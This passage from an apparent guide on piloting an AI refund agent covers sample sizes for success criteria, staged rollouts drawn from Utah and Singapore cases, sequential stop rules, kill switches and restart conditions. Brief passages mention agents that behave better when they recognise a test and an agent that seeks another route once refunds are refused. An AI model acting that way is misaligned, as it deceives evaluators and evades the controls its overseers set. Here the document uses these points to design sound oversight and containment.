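The baseline is how accurately staff make these decisions now. To measure it, a second employee can check 200 past decisions against the written policy, using the same definition of a correct decision that will apply to the agent. If 188 were correct, staff accuracy in the sample was 94%, although with a sample of that size the true rate could be anywhere from about 90% to 97%.

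The shop already counts a case as correct if the decision, amount, customer and email are all correct, but it also needs to decide how to score handoffs and lucky guesses. If the agent passes a ticket to an employee, the shop can judge the final outcome and count the employee's time as a cost. If the agent pays the right amount for a broken lamp without opening the photo, the result is correct only by luck. Chatrath and colleagues let each company decide whether success also requires following the right procedure, and the shop should probably require it for damage claims.

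In a success rate, a $2 overpayment and a leaked address count equally as failures. For this reason, Chatrath and colleagues allow a separate limit on severe harm. The shop can add such a limit to its success criteria in one sentence.

The sample has to come from ordinary work, and choosing requests at random is better than letting the process owner pick "representative" ones. The cases should also be independent. Running the agent three times on one ticket counts as one case, and forty refunds from a single product recall are closer to one case than to forty.

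The cost limit has to include people's time. Suppose an employee costs $30 an hour and the agent costs $0.20 a request. A four-minute review then costs $2, and reviewing 30% of requests adds $0.60 to the average. Rechecking 20 refunds a day adds another $0.20, for a total of $1.00 a request. If staff now spend six minutes on each request, handling it without the agent costs $3.00, so the agent saves $2.00. If reviews turn out to take eight minutes, the total with the agent rises to $1.60 and the saving falls to $1.40.

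The finished criterion might read:

> Of 900 randomly chosen requests not used to adjust the agent, at least 882 meet the attached definition of a correct outcome. No customer receives another customer's data. The expected cost per request under the final review rules, including reviews and rechecks, is at most $1.50.

An employee approves every draft during this stage but will later review only 30% of requests, so the test needs another rule for counting results. For requests that would still be reviewed later, the shop counts the result after the employee's decision. For the rest, it counts the agent's original draft, even if the employee corrected it, because nobody will correct such drafts later. Chatrath and colleagues combine accepted and reviewed cases in the same way.

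Sixty reviews a day take four hours, and the second employee's independent decisions take about four more. Over three weeks, this adds up to 120 hours of work, which costs $3,600. If the agent then saves the shop $400 a day, the savings cover the cost of the test in nine working days.

### Frozen rules and fresh cases

Suppose the agent fails ten test tickets because their photos are blurry. The engineer adds an instruction for handling blurry photos and reruns the same tickets, and all ten succeed. The instruction may be a real improvement, but the second run is poor evidence of it, because the engineer wrote the instruction with those ten tickets in mind and new photos may be blurry in other ways.

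Chatrath and colleagues tested their thresholds on cases they had not used to choose them. Before such a test, the company should freeze the agent's instructions, model version and limits, the review triggers, the definition of a correct case, and the number of cases. If the agent fails, the company may change anything, but it needs new cases for the next attempt.

Freezing the number of cases matters because it is tempting to extend a test that has just failed. The next part explains why 59 cases without a failure, 93 with one or 124 with two each support 95% reliability. A system that is right exactly 95% of the time has at most a 5% chance of passing any one of these tests. But if the shop starts with 59 cases, continues to 93 if there is a failure, and then to 124 if there is another, the same system has about a 9% chance of passing at some point, almost twice the risk the shop thinks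 it has accepted.

Chatrath and colleagues qualify an arrangement only if the lower end of the plausible range for its rate, and not just the measured rate, is above the target. The lower end depends on the number of cases.

### How many cases are enough

If a system is right 95% of the time, the chance that it handles *n* separate cases without a failure is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. For 58 cases this is 5.1%, and for 59 it is 4.8%. After 59 clean cases, the shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the system is right at least 95% of the time, because a worse system would rarely have produced such a run. The same reasoning gives the number of cases the shop needs if it allows a failure or two:

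| Reliability to support | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 cases | 93 cases | 124 cases |
| 97% | 99 cases | 157 cases | 208 cases |

The shop's target is 97%, so 99 cases without a mistake would be enough, and it receives that many requests in half a day. But a good system would usually fail this test. In the arrangement from the section on human review, the agent and an employee together get 98.3% of requests right, which meets the target, but they have only about an 18% chance of handling 99 requests without a mistake.

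A larger sample solves this by leaving room for some failures. With 900 cases and at most 18 failures, an arrangement that is right 98.3% of the time passes about four times in five, while one that is right only 97% of the time passes less than one time in twenty. This is why the shop needs at least 882 correct cases, or 98%, to support a claim of 97%.

The shop needs to calculate reliability separately for smaller groups of customers. If one customer in ten writes poor English, about 90 of the 900 requests will come from such customers. Even if all 90 ended correctly, the shop could claim a reliability of only about 97% for that group. With a few failures, it could not tell whether the agent treats these customers worse.

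A pilot can miss rare but serious failures. If none occurs in 500 cases, the true rate could still be about 0.6% (roughly three divided by the number of clean cases). At 200 requests a day, that is 1.2 serious failures a day. The shop could tolerate this rate for $20 overpayments, but sending customers' addresses to strangers that often would cause a scandal within a week.

A pilot of a few hundred cases can measure common errors but not rare ones. The agent handles about 50,000 requests in a year of 250 working days, so showing that it leaks an address less than once a year would take about 150,000 requests without a leak, or three years. For rare and severe errors, the shop has to rely on limits that hold however the agent behaves, such as the hourly cap on refunds and the email tool that fills in the address itself.

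### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah lets companies test AI under temporary exceptions to state rules, and the stages of two of these pilots are public. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI prescribes acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* says the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would end it near the 600th.

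Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested the AI on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Patients also check in every week, and those who don't improve move to a clinician, so the company can learn about patients' results as well as the AI's decisions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow a written safety protocol, which the parties can change only in a signed document. The shop could use the same rule to keep its own criteria fixed.

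If 100 patients are treated without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be about 3%. With 500 patients, it could still be about 0.6%. The AI may prescribe only treatments that patients apply to the skin, and the company's clinicians handle everything else. That restriction probably does more to prevent severe harm than reviewing the first 100 prescriptions could.

The older pilot began in January 2026 and has produced results. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, and every renewal for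 the next 1,000 patients after it reaches the pharmacy. They then check 5–10% of renewals each month. The review plan lists measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no target for any of them, so the most important decision, whether to give the AI more freedom, depends on somebody's judgement at the time.

Doctronic and the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They found 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. A second physician then reviewed the disputed renewals, which brought the share of recommended renewals accepted by at least one physician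 to 97%. As Fierce Healthcare describes it, only the disputed renewals got a second review, so the review could only raise the rate.

These figures give very different success rates, depending on what counts as a right decision:

| What counts as a right decision | Share of all requests |
|---|---|
| The first physician agreed with the renewal or the escalation | 85% |
| Either physician accepted the renewal, or the first agreed with the escalation | 89% |
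| Either physician accepted the renewal, or the AI escalated the case for any reason | 98% |

A company that chose its definition after seeing the results could report anything from 85% to 98%. The last definition has some justification, since the state welcomes overcaution in a new system, but it would give a perfect score to an AI that escalated everything. That is another reason for the shop to have a cost limit.

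An agreement rate of 91% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often physicians agree with each other. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another, but gives neither rate. This is the right comparison, and the shop should make it too by having two employees decide the same tickets separately. If they agree on only 93% of damage claims, the shop needs to improve its written policy before it can hold an agent to 97%.

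Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data, and the sample was small. Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, objected that there was little information on the system's performance and no plan for an independent evaluation, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reported serious incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit, because most measures of benefit come in later phases.

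After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase. That is slow for a twelve-month agreement, but moving on just to stay on schedule would be worse. A co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, but the earlier results would then no longer describe the system in use. Fierce Healthcare also describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases, whereas the draft agreement has physicians review all of them. If each of the 1,000 patients had one renewal, a full review finding no serious errors would rule out serious-error rates above about 0.3%, while a 10% sample finding none would rule out only rates above about 3%.

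The shop can also learn from how the pilot treated the people it affected. The medical licensing board says it heard about the pilot only after launch. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter of concern, and the board called for the pilot's suspension. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied to the letter. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group, which would have been more useful if they had set it up in December.

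### Rollouts in Singapore's framework

Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, published in May 2026, adds more than ten cases from companies and public bodies. The law firm Rajah & Tann, which contributed to the update, summarises several of them in *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*.

The clearest example of a staged rollout is how GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, introduced coding agents to the government. In the first phase, only GovTech's own employees could use the agents, only on low-risk systems, and without external tools. Meanwhile, the agency built central logging and monitoring, tested its safeguards against attacks, and worked out how to connect approved tools safely. It also found ways to reduce the mental load on the people approving the agents' actions, which is hard to learn from a replay.

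GovTech restricted users, systems and tools at once. The shop can restrict refund amounts, types of request and the number of refunds a day. It should relax only one of these limits at a time. If it raises the refund limit to $100 and adds damage claims in the same week, it won't know which change caused any rise in complaints.

Different kinds of work can stay at different stages of automation permanently. At Dayos, for example, whose sorting of IT tickets appeared in the first section, the agent resets passwords on its own, subject to biweekly audits, but can't change anyone's permissions. Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* describes a tool at the bank OCBC that drafts memos on where customers' wealth came from, for people to review and validate. For work like that, drafting may be the right final stage.

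Tencent's coding agent needs approval by default before it edits files or runs commands, and it explains complicated commands in plain English. Workday, which uses agents for recruiting and scheduling, tells people at the start that they are dealing with AI. The shop should also tell its customers this during the pilot and give them a way to reach an employee, since customers who know that an agent decided their request are more likely to question a strange answer.

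Rajah & Tann's summary gives no error rates, sample sizes or conditions for moving to the next phase. The cases are good evidence that organisations can roll agents out gradually, but not that doing so prevented any particular harm.

### Why a pilot can look better than the work that follows

Pilots often start with easy cases, for good reasons, but the shop can't assume the results will hold for other requests. In the earlier example, 30% of requests are difficult and the agent gets 94.1% of all requests right without review. The same agent would get 96.7% right in a pilot where only 10% of requests are difficult.

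Random selection prevents this only for the weeks the pilot runs. A September pilot won't include the Christmas presents that people return in January without an order number. The shop can add old January tickets to the replay, but should also keep the caps tight until the agent has been through its first January. Dishonest customers will also be rare in a pilot, because they haven't yet discovered which claims the agent accepts.

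Extra attention from staff is harder to remove. During the pilot, the reviewer knows that the boss will look at the results, the engineer watches the alarms all day, and everyone remembers the workshop. Suppose the reviewer catches eight of the nine wrong proposals they review each day during the pilot, but only five a few months later. Even with the same agent, total mistakes would rise from 3.8 to 6.8 a day, and the share of requests handled correctly would fall from 98.1% to 96.6%, below the target.

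The three-week test also has this weakness. During the test, only about 18 of the 60 daily reviews are for requests that would normally need review. Later all 60 will be, so the reviewer's job gets harder just as the attention fades. The shop can partly correct for this by giving the reviewer a few full days of difficult tickets before the test ends. It should also keep planting mistakes after the pilot and compare the catch rate with the one measured during the test.

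The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, partly because developers optimise them to do well on important tests. An agent that recognises a test might follow the refund policy more strictly than it would with a real customer. The agencies give no figures for how often this happens, and a shop can't tell from the logs why its agent acted as it did.

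To make the test harder for the agent to recognise, test tickets should be real tickets with plausible substitutes for the personal details, not messages from "Test Customer" at 1 Example Street. The test payment system should respond as the real one does, including occasional delays. The engineer can then compare the agent's results on similar tickets across the stages. If the agent declines 20% of damage claims in the replay but only 8% once it drafts for real customers, the cause might be a change in the claims, a fault in the test system or an agent that treats real customers differently. The agent should stay at the drafting stage until the engineer knows the cause.

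## Stop criteria and how to carry out a stop

The shop uses its success criterion to decide whether the refund agent moves to the next stage of the pilot. Before the first real refund, it also has to write down what would make it interrupt or abandon the agent.

### Pause, return or end

A pause takes the agent off live work for hours or days while somebody finds out what happened. A return moves it back to an earlier stage, for example from issuing small refunds on its own to drafting them for approval. Ending the project means staff keep the work and the engineer deletes the agent's accounts.

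If the only way to stop the agent is to end the project, nobody will want to do so over two odd refunds. A pause costs less: while the agent issues 20 refunds a day on its own, staff can take over that work for $60 a day, which covers two hours at six minutes per refund.

A return suits a fault that affects one kind of request, or one the engineer understands but hasn't fixed yet. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend rolling back an agent's autonomy and access in response to failures. *Cutting Your Losses*, an article about big projects that go wrong, also treats redirecting a project, not just abandoning it, as a way to reduce commitment.

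### Single events and rates

Some failures justify a stop the first time they happen. If the agent changes a customer's bank details, a block that should have prevented this isn't working, and a stop is justified no matter how many other refunds were correct. The same applies if a customer's private data reaches a stranger. Lost telemetry also justifies a stop, even if no customer has been harmed, because without records the shop can't tell whether the agent has met any of the other stop criteria.

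Ordinary mistakes need a different trigger, so the group has to choose an error rate that will stop the pilot, measured over a set time window and a known number of cases. An agent that gets 98% of refunds right will make about 16 mistakes in the 800 refunds of the eight-week stage, so a rule to stop at the first mistake would stop almost every pilot.

The list below is a synthesis for the stage in which the agent issues up to 20 refunds a day on its own, each for $25 or less. It assumes the agent also drafts 60 other requests a day for an employee to approve.

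| Trigger | Number and window | Data source | Person responsible | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single events** | | | | |
| Completed forbidden effect | 1, at any time | Payment system, order database | Security specialist | Pause |
| Refund without a required approval | 1, at any time | Payment system's approval records | Security specialist | Pause |
| Customer's data reaches someone else | 1, at any time | Email log, complaints | Privacy specialist | Pause |
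| Refund above a cap | 1 over $25, or a 21st in one day | Payment system | Engineer | Automatic pause |
| Lost telemetry | 1 refund without a log entry, or 10 minutes without the log's test signal | Log compared with payment system | Engineer | Automatic pause |
| **Rates** | | | | |
| Blocked attempts at forbidden actions | 10 in a day | Log of the check at the tool boundary | Security specialist | Automatic pause |
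| Refunds that the payment provider did not accept | 3 in any hour | Provider's confirmations | Engineer | Automatic pause |
| Wrong refunds | A score of 2.89, updated every morning | Recheck of every refund | Process owner | Automatic pause, then return to drafting |
| Drafts that the reviewer corrects | More than 60 of 300 in a week | Approval records | Front-line worker | Return the worst kind of request to staff |
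| Planted mistakes that the reviewer catches | Fewer than 10 of 20 in a month | List of planted requests | Process owner | Pause drafting |
| Expected cost per request under the final review rules | Over $1.50 for four weeks | Timesheets, supplier's invoices | Process owner | End, unless a cheaper design is ready |
| Failed 900-case drafting tests | 2 | Test results | Person who accepts the residual risk | End |

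The limit on corrected drafts allows for difficult work. If 15% of drafts were wrong and the reviewer caught them all, the reviewer would correct about 45 of 300 in a normal week. Chance alone would push the weekly count above 60 in only about 5% of eight-week pilots.

The agencies suggest rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. OpenAI would limit automatic responses to containment steps that people have already approved, and leave serious or ambiguous incidents to human judgement. The shop can do both by letting the payment system pause refunds automatically at any hour, while people decide whether to resume or end the agent's use. Any employee should also be able to pause the agent without asking permission, since a needless pause does so little harm.

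### Why a daily check stops good agents

The score in the row on wrong refunds needs explaining, because a simpler rule seems good enough. The shop could pause the agent whenever the morning recheck finds two or more mistakes among the previous day's 20 refunds.

Suppose the agent's true error rate is 2%, which the shop accepts. On any one day, it has a 6% chance of making two or more mistakes in 20 refunds. A rule that stops the agent after any such day would have a 92% chance of stopping it during the 40 working days of this stage. If the shop raised the limit to three mistakes, the rule would still stop this agent in about one pilot in four, and it would take almost nine working days on average to stop an agent with a 6% error rate.

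Looking at the total so far instead of each day separately reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often researchers would find a difference between two equally good treatments if they tested the accumulating results again and again. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate for a single look has these rates for several:

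| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

Companies that test changes to their websites have the same problem. In *Always Valid Inference*, Johari and Pekelis (2015) call the usual statistics "wholly unreliable" when people make decisions while continuously monitoring a test.

One remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look. For up to ten looks, Pocock recommends stopping only for a difference significant at the 1% level, but the shop would have to fix the number of looks in advance. A sequential test suits a pilot better because it lets the shop look after every refund.

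### A score for each refund

The statistician Abraham Wald described the sequential probability ratio test in 1945, and manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War. The group chooses four numbers:

- an acceptable error rate, here 2%;
- an unacceptable error rate, here 6%;
- the chance of stopping an acceptable agent, here 5%;
- the chance of failing to stop an unacceptable one, here 10%.

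A mistake is three times as likely from an agent with a 6% error rate as from one with a 2% rate. A correct refund is slightly less likely from the worse agent, at 94% against 98%. The test multiplies these ratios together as cases come in, and it uses logarithms so that people can add instead:

mistake: ln(0.06 ÷ 0.02) = +1.099

correct refund: ln(0.94 ÷ 0.98) = −0.042

stop the agent at: ln(0.90 ÷ 0.05) = +2.89

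settle in the agent's favour at: ln(0.10 ÷ 0.95) = −2.25

The score starts at zero. When it reaches 2.89, the results so far are 18 times as likely to come from a 6% agent as from a 2% agent. The engineer can turn the formula into a table that anyone can use:

| Mistakes so far | Stop if they come within the first | Settle in the agent's favour after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 55 cases |
| 1 | – | 82 cases |
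| 2 | – | 109 cases |
| 3 | 12 cases | 137 cases |
| 4 | 40 cases | 164 cases |
| 5 | 67 cases | 191 cases |

Suppose the agent gets all 20 refunds right on Monday, gets two of 20 wrong on Tuesday, and makes no more mistakes. The score is −0.83 after Monday's refunds, rises to 0.61 after Tuesday's, and drops below zero again after Wednesday's. It reaches −2.25 at the 109th refund, the ninth on the following Monday. The rule of two mistakes a day would have stopped this agent on Tuesday.

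If the true error rate is 2% or 6%, the test takes a little over 100 cases on average to reach a decision, which is just over a week at 20 refunds a day. A fixed-length test with the same two risks would need almost 200. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same risks needs fewer cases on average. The real chance of a false stop is closer to 3% than 5%, because the last mistake usually carries the score well past the line.

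*AgentAssay* (2026) proposes the same test to check whether a change has made an AI agent worse. In the paper's worked example, the test needs an average of 34 trials to detect a fall in an agent's success rate from 90% to 80%, but the paper's formula gives about 53. Companies should therefore recalculate the reported savings before planning around them.

The success criterion still applies after a result in the agent's favour. After 55 cases without an error, the shop has good evidence against an error rate of 6%, but the true rate could still be about 5%, which is above the shop's 3% limit.

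### What the score assumes

The cases have to be independent, as in the drafting test, so that one misread recall notice isn't scored as 20 mistakes. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) corrects for related cases at Meta, where the same users appear in a test day after day, by calculating how many independent observations the data is worth. By its formula, 20 refunds with a correlation of 0.2 between each pair are worth only about four independent ones. The shop can use a cruder method and count each recall or each customer once.

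The shop also has to learn about mistakes quickly. Pocock points out that a stopping rule works only with prompt feedback, since patients keep entering a trial while doctors wait for earlier results. The morning recheck keeps the delay to one day, and the caps limit refunds in that time to $500. But if a customer returns a box with a brick in it, the shop may not discover the mistake until someone opens the box weeks later. The shop should add such mistakes to the score when it finds them.

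Mistakes that are overlooked weaken the stop rule more than mistakes that are found late. If the employee who rechecks refunds misses a quarter of the mistakes, an agent with a 6% error rate appears to have a rate of 4.5%, and the chance of failing to stop it rises from 10% to roughly 30%. Once the shop has measured what share of mistakes the employee catches, it can allow for the missed ones by entering lower error rates in the formula.

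If the true rate lies between 2% and 6%, the score can stay between the two lines for a long time. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests this may be why medical researchers seldom adopted Wald's test. The shop therefore needs to limit the length of the test. If the score has reached neither line after 400 refunds, or four weeks, the agent goes back to drafting.

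Finally, the test requires the error rate to stay the same throughout. If an agent does excellent work for three weeks and then gets worse, the low score it has built up will hide the new mistakes. Once the test has settled in the agent's favour, the shop should switch to a cumulative sum chart, which *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes for monitoring surgeons. The chart uses the same points for each case, but the score never falls below zero, so past success can't offset later mistakes.

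This chart runs indefinitely, so it will eventually raise a false alarm. With the line still at 2.89, an acceptable agent would trigger one about every 1,300 refunds, or every 13 weeks at 20 a day. The chart would detect a rise to 6% after about 90 refunds. Raising the line to 4.5 would make false alarms several times rarer but increase the delay to about 150 refunds. The shop might prefer the higher line because needless pauses would make people less willing to act on the chart's alarms.

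### Why people carry on with failing projects

A correct score is useless if nobody acts on it. Psychologists call it "escalation of commitment" when people keep investing in a course of action despite evidence that it is failing. Keil and Mähring (2010) observe in *Is Your Project Turning into a Black Hole?* that projects get into this state "one day at a time".

In Barry Staw's classic 1976 experiment, people played a manager dividing money between two parts of a company. They gave the most to the part they had backed before when they were personally responsible for that earlier choice. Keil, Mann and Rai acknowledge in *Why Software Projects Escalate* (2000) that some later studies found no such effect under very similar conditions.

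Keil and his co-authors received 579 responses to a survey of information systems auditors. The more experienced respondents estimated that 30% to 40% of software projects escalate. Escalated projects continued for an average of 21 months past the point when the auditor thought the company should have ended or redirected them.

| | Escalated projects | Other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Completed and successful | 23% | 84% |
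| Average overrun on budget | 156% | 18% |
| Average overrun on schedule | 133% | 22% |

These figures are more than 25 years old, and the comparison makes the theory look stronger than it is, because an auditor who knows that a project failed is more likely to remember that somebody should have stopped it. Still, the reasons managers gave are familiar. The attitude that best distinguished escalated projects from others was that the team had come too far, or was too close to the end, to quit. The paper also describes a "mum effect", in which employees hide bad news from their superiors, and a "deaf effect", in which superiors hear it and carry on.

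At the shop, the process owner may have spent months arguing for the agent. If they also compile the weekly error figures, the person who accepts the risk may never hear about the bad weeks. The figures should therefore go automatically from the payment system and the recheck to both people.

There is much less research on current AI agents. Counts of abandoned agent pilots would not show whether companies persist too long, because they include companies that were right to drop a bad agent after a week. Before using a consultancy's figure, the shop should find out what the firm counted as a pilot, whom it asked, whether the number is a measurement or a forecast, and whether the firm sells help with failing projects.

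### Whether rules set beforehand help

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested five ways to make people give up on a failing product, using controlled experiments with senior executives. Giving the executives better information did little, as did having them commit at launch to their own stopping rule. Committing them to a rule set for them worked much better, and bringing in a new person to make the decision worked slightly better still. None of the five methods completely removed the bias towards continuing.

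A workshop group that writes its own stop criteria is using a method close to the one that helped least. The shop can move closer to the better methods if the person who accepts the residual risk sets the final numbers and someone who didn't run the pilot decides whether to restart.

A stopping rule can even make people more likely to continue. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave 128 business students a case about a failing car part. All of them learned that the product had reached a market share of 23.75%, and some also learned that it needed at least 25%. Of those given this rule, 72.6% voted to continue, compared with 50.8% of the others. The difference was large among people who had played no part in launching the product (68.8% with the rule, 35.5% without). Among those responsible for the launch, it was smaller (76.7% and 66.7%) and could easily be due to chance. In a second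 version, with a limit of 10% and a result of 9.5%, the rule made less difference and the evidence was weaker.

Liang's explanation is that the limit becomes a target, and a product just below it seems nearly successful. The students were working on paper and lost nothing by continuing. But the near miss is realistic. The score for three mistakes in 12 refunds is 2.92, barely past the line, and somebody will say it hardly counts.

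Even people who intend to follow a stop rule tend to wait. According to Perini and colleagues, experimenters often want more data to confirm an early result before acting on it. If they keep collecting data after a signal to abandon a change, the change gets extra chances to look good, and the planned error rates no longer apply. Perini and colleagues recommend having software carry out the stop, with exceptions only for data problems listed in the rule in advance.

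The shop should do the same by connecting the score to the payment system, so that the pause happens without a meeting. It should also hide the running score from the employee who rechecks refunds, because an employee who knows that one more mistake will stop the pilot may judge a doubtful refund more leniently. Pocock advises some secrecy about interim results for a similar reason.

Stop rules also have a drawback, because persistence is sometimes right. Priandi, Fernandez and Sandeep use an Indonesian government project to argue in *‘Escalation of Commitment’ as a Force for Good?* that feedback can usually be interpreted in more than one way. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester treat abandoning a promising project too early as a separate error in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*.

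The stop list ends the project after the agent fails the drafting test twice, because each further test gives a substandard agent another chance to pass by luck. An agent that just misses the standard has almost a 5% chance of passing each test, and about a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. The rule applies even though a third test may seem worth paying for. The $3,600 spent on each of the first two tests can't be recovered, a third would cost another $3,600, and an agent that passed would save $400 a day, or about $100,000 in a working year, so even a one-in-ten chance of passing would seem to justify the price. If someone later proposes a substantially different agent, the group can assess it as a new project.

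### Halting the agent and revoking its access

Once the shop has decided to stop, it has to both end the agent's task and revoke its credentials. OpenAI explains that ending the task may leave a credential valid in another service, while revoking a credential does not stop work already under way.

Suppose the engineer closes the refund agent's program at 10:52. The payment system still pays a refund that the program submitted a moment earlier. The email tool has its own credential, so it sends two more messages from its queue. If a thief has copied the agent's credential, closing the program does not stop the thief from using it.

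Revoking access without halting the program is risky too, because the agent might respond to refused refunds by looking for another way to issue them. The shop should therefore build one switch that blocks the agent's account in the payment system, empties the queues for refunds and emails, and closes the program within seconds. The engineer then tries an old credential to confirm that every system rejects it.

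The switch also needs narrower settings. Clinton describes three in Anthropic's Claude Cowork. An administrator can cut off every user's connections at once, even in active sessions, or remove one group's access, or disable changes through a single connection. He advises working out all three before an incident. For the refund agent, the settings could switch off everything, only damage claims, or only payments, with the agent still drafting. OpenAI advises removing the narrowest risky capability, which is sensible when the cause is obvious. But if nobody knows why a stranger received a refund, the shop should switch off everything and restore the safe parts later.

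### Half-finished refunds

Stopping an agent leaves some tickets half-finished. An employee who restarts them without checking could pay people twice, so someone first has to compare the records in the ticket system, the payment system and the email log for every open ticket.

| What the records show | What could go wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requested a refund, but there is no result | An employee issues it again | Ask the payment provider whether the money left |
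| The customer has the money, but the ticket is open | An employee issues it again | Send the confirmation and close the ticket |
| The customer has a confirmation, but no money left | The customer waits for nothing | Decide whether the shop owes the refund, then pay or apologise |
| A draft is waiting for approval | Someone approves it out of habit | Cancel it and decide the request afresh |
| The agent declined the request | The customer never objects | Reopen it if the fault could have affected refusals |

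After a stop, staff have to check the agent's work back to the start of the fault. If a new version introduced the fault on Tuesday morning and the score triggered a stop on Friday morning, they have to recheck all 60 refunds the agent issued in between, including those nobody complained about. The version number in each log entry makes these refunds easy to find.

OpenAI bases the severity of an incident on what changed, what is still active and whether other deployments have the same weakness. A shop with a second agent that answers delivery questions should check whether both agents use the same email tool.

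### Handing the work back to staff

During the pilot, staff can easily take over the agent's 20 refunds a day. After a year of wider use, they may no longer be able to take over its work so easily. Handling all 200 daily requests by hand takes 20 hours, which is the work of two and a half full-time employees. If the shop has kept only one, who can decide 80 requests a day, the backlog grows by 120 a day and reaches 600 after a working week. The manager would then be under great pressure to restart the agent before anyone had found the fault.

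To prepare for this, the shop can train employees from other teams and have each decide ten requests a week without the agent, which also keeps their knowledge of the policy fresh. Ordinary code can issue refunds for returned items that the warehouse has scanned. The shop can send customers a standard email saying that refunds will take a few days longer. The agencies recommend designing agents to keep some functions when others fail, so the refund agent might still sort tickets by type without access to payments.

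The group should write down how many days of manual work the shop can manage and compare that with how long a repair might take. If the shop can manage three days, it shouldn't reassign its experienced refund staff.

### Drills

OpenAI recommends running drills before giving an agent broad autonomy, including one for a compromised capability and one for an attempted transfer of sensitive data. In the first, the engineer could use the agent's credential in the test system as a thief would, without telling the person on duty. In the second, the engineer could ask for other customers' addresses in a test ticket.

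Somebody should time each step. The result might look like this:

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| From the first wrong action to the alarm | 4 |
| From the alarm to a person who responds | 11 |
| From that person to the switch | 2 |
| From the switch to the last effect in any system | 8 |
| **Total** | **25** |

The group can now replace the two hours it assumed in its blast-radius estimate with 25 minutes. The last eight minutes would be the most useful finding, because they show that some credential or queue survived the switch. The shop should repeat the drill on a Friday evening and on a day when the engineer is away. At least once, it should also have staff handle every request for a whole day, because a technical drill can't show how quickly the backlog grows.

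### Conditions for restarting

OpenAI advises companies to document what they require before an agent resumes work. The shop could require all of the following:

- Someone has reproduced the failure in the test system and the fix prevents it, or someone has examined every mistake and found no common cause.
- Staff have repaired the affected orders and contacted the customers.
- The engineer has issued new credentials and confirmed that the old ones fail.
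- The fixed agent has passed a replay on tickets that the engineer didn't use to develop the fix.
- A person who did not run the pilot has agreed to the restart in writing.

If the agent completed a forbidden action, the engineer also has to repeat the direct tests of every forbidden row in the permissions table, because one trusted block has failed and others may share its weakness.

If the trouble began with an update, going back to the previous version may be the quickest repair. The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions so that a company can return to known good behaviour. They also suggest Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a companion to STPA, for investigating incidents. At the shop, investigators using CAST would ask why the reviewer, the alarm and the payment system all let a wrong refund through, as well as why the agent proposed it.

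A stop caused by the score is harder to resolve if the mistakes have nothing in common, because it may have been a false alarm. The agent should still return to drafting until it has met the success criterion on new cases, because setting the score back to zero and carrying on would give it a second attempt at the test. An agent with a 6% error rate has a 10% chance of passing in one attempt and about a 19% chance if the shop allows two. When the agent acts alone again, it starts with the original caps.

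## Who approves the deployment and when it must be assessed again

Caps, human review, alarms and stop criteria reduce the harm the refund agent can do, but some risk remains, called the residual risk. When the agent first acts alone, it could still pay out $500 a day in wrong refunds, and a tired reviewer could approve an email containing someone else's address. IMDA points out that some residual risk will always remain, and leaves each organisation to judge whether it is tolerable. Somebody has to make that judgement in the last 15 minutes of the second session.

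### Four verdicts

The verdicts below are a synthesis.

| Verdict | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The remaining harm is tolerable with safeguards that already work | The engineer has tried every forbidden action, and the systems blocked them all |
| Approve with conditions | One or two known fixes would make it tolerable | The payment system still accepts two refunds for one returned item |
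| Redesign | The agent can reach or do too much, and the fix isn't obvious | The only available credential opens every customer's order |
| Refuse | No affordable design makes the harm tolerable, or the work doesn't need an agent | The payment provider can't restrict refunds to the original card |

After a redesign, the group has to meet again. After a conditional approval it doesn't, so each condition needs a person to check it and something that prevents an early start. At the shop, the engineer could withhold the agent's live credentials until the conditions are met. The record might read:

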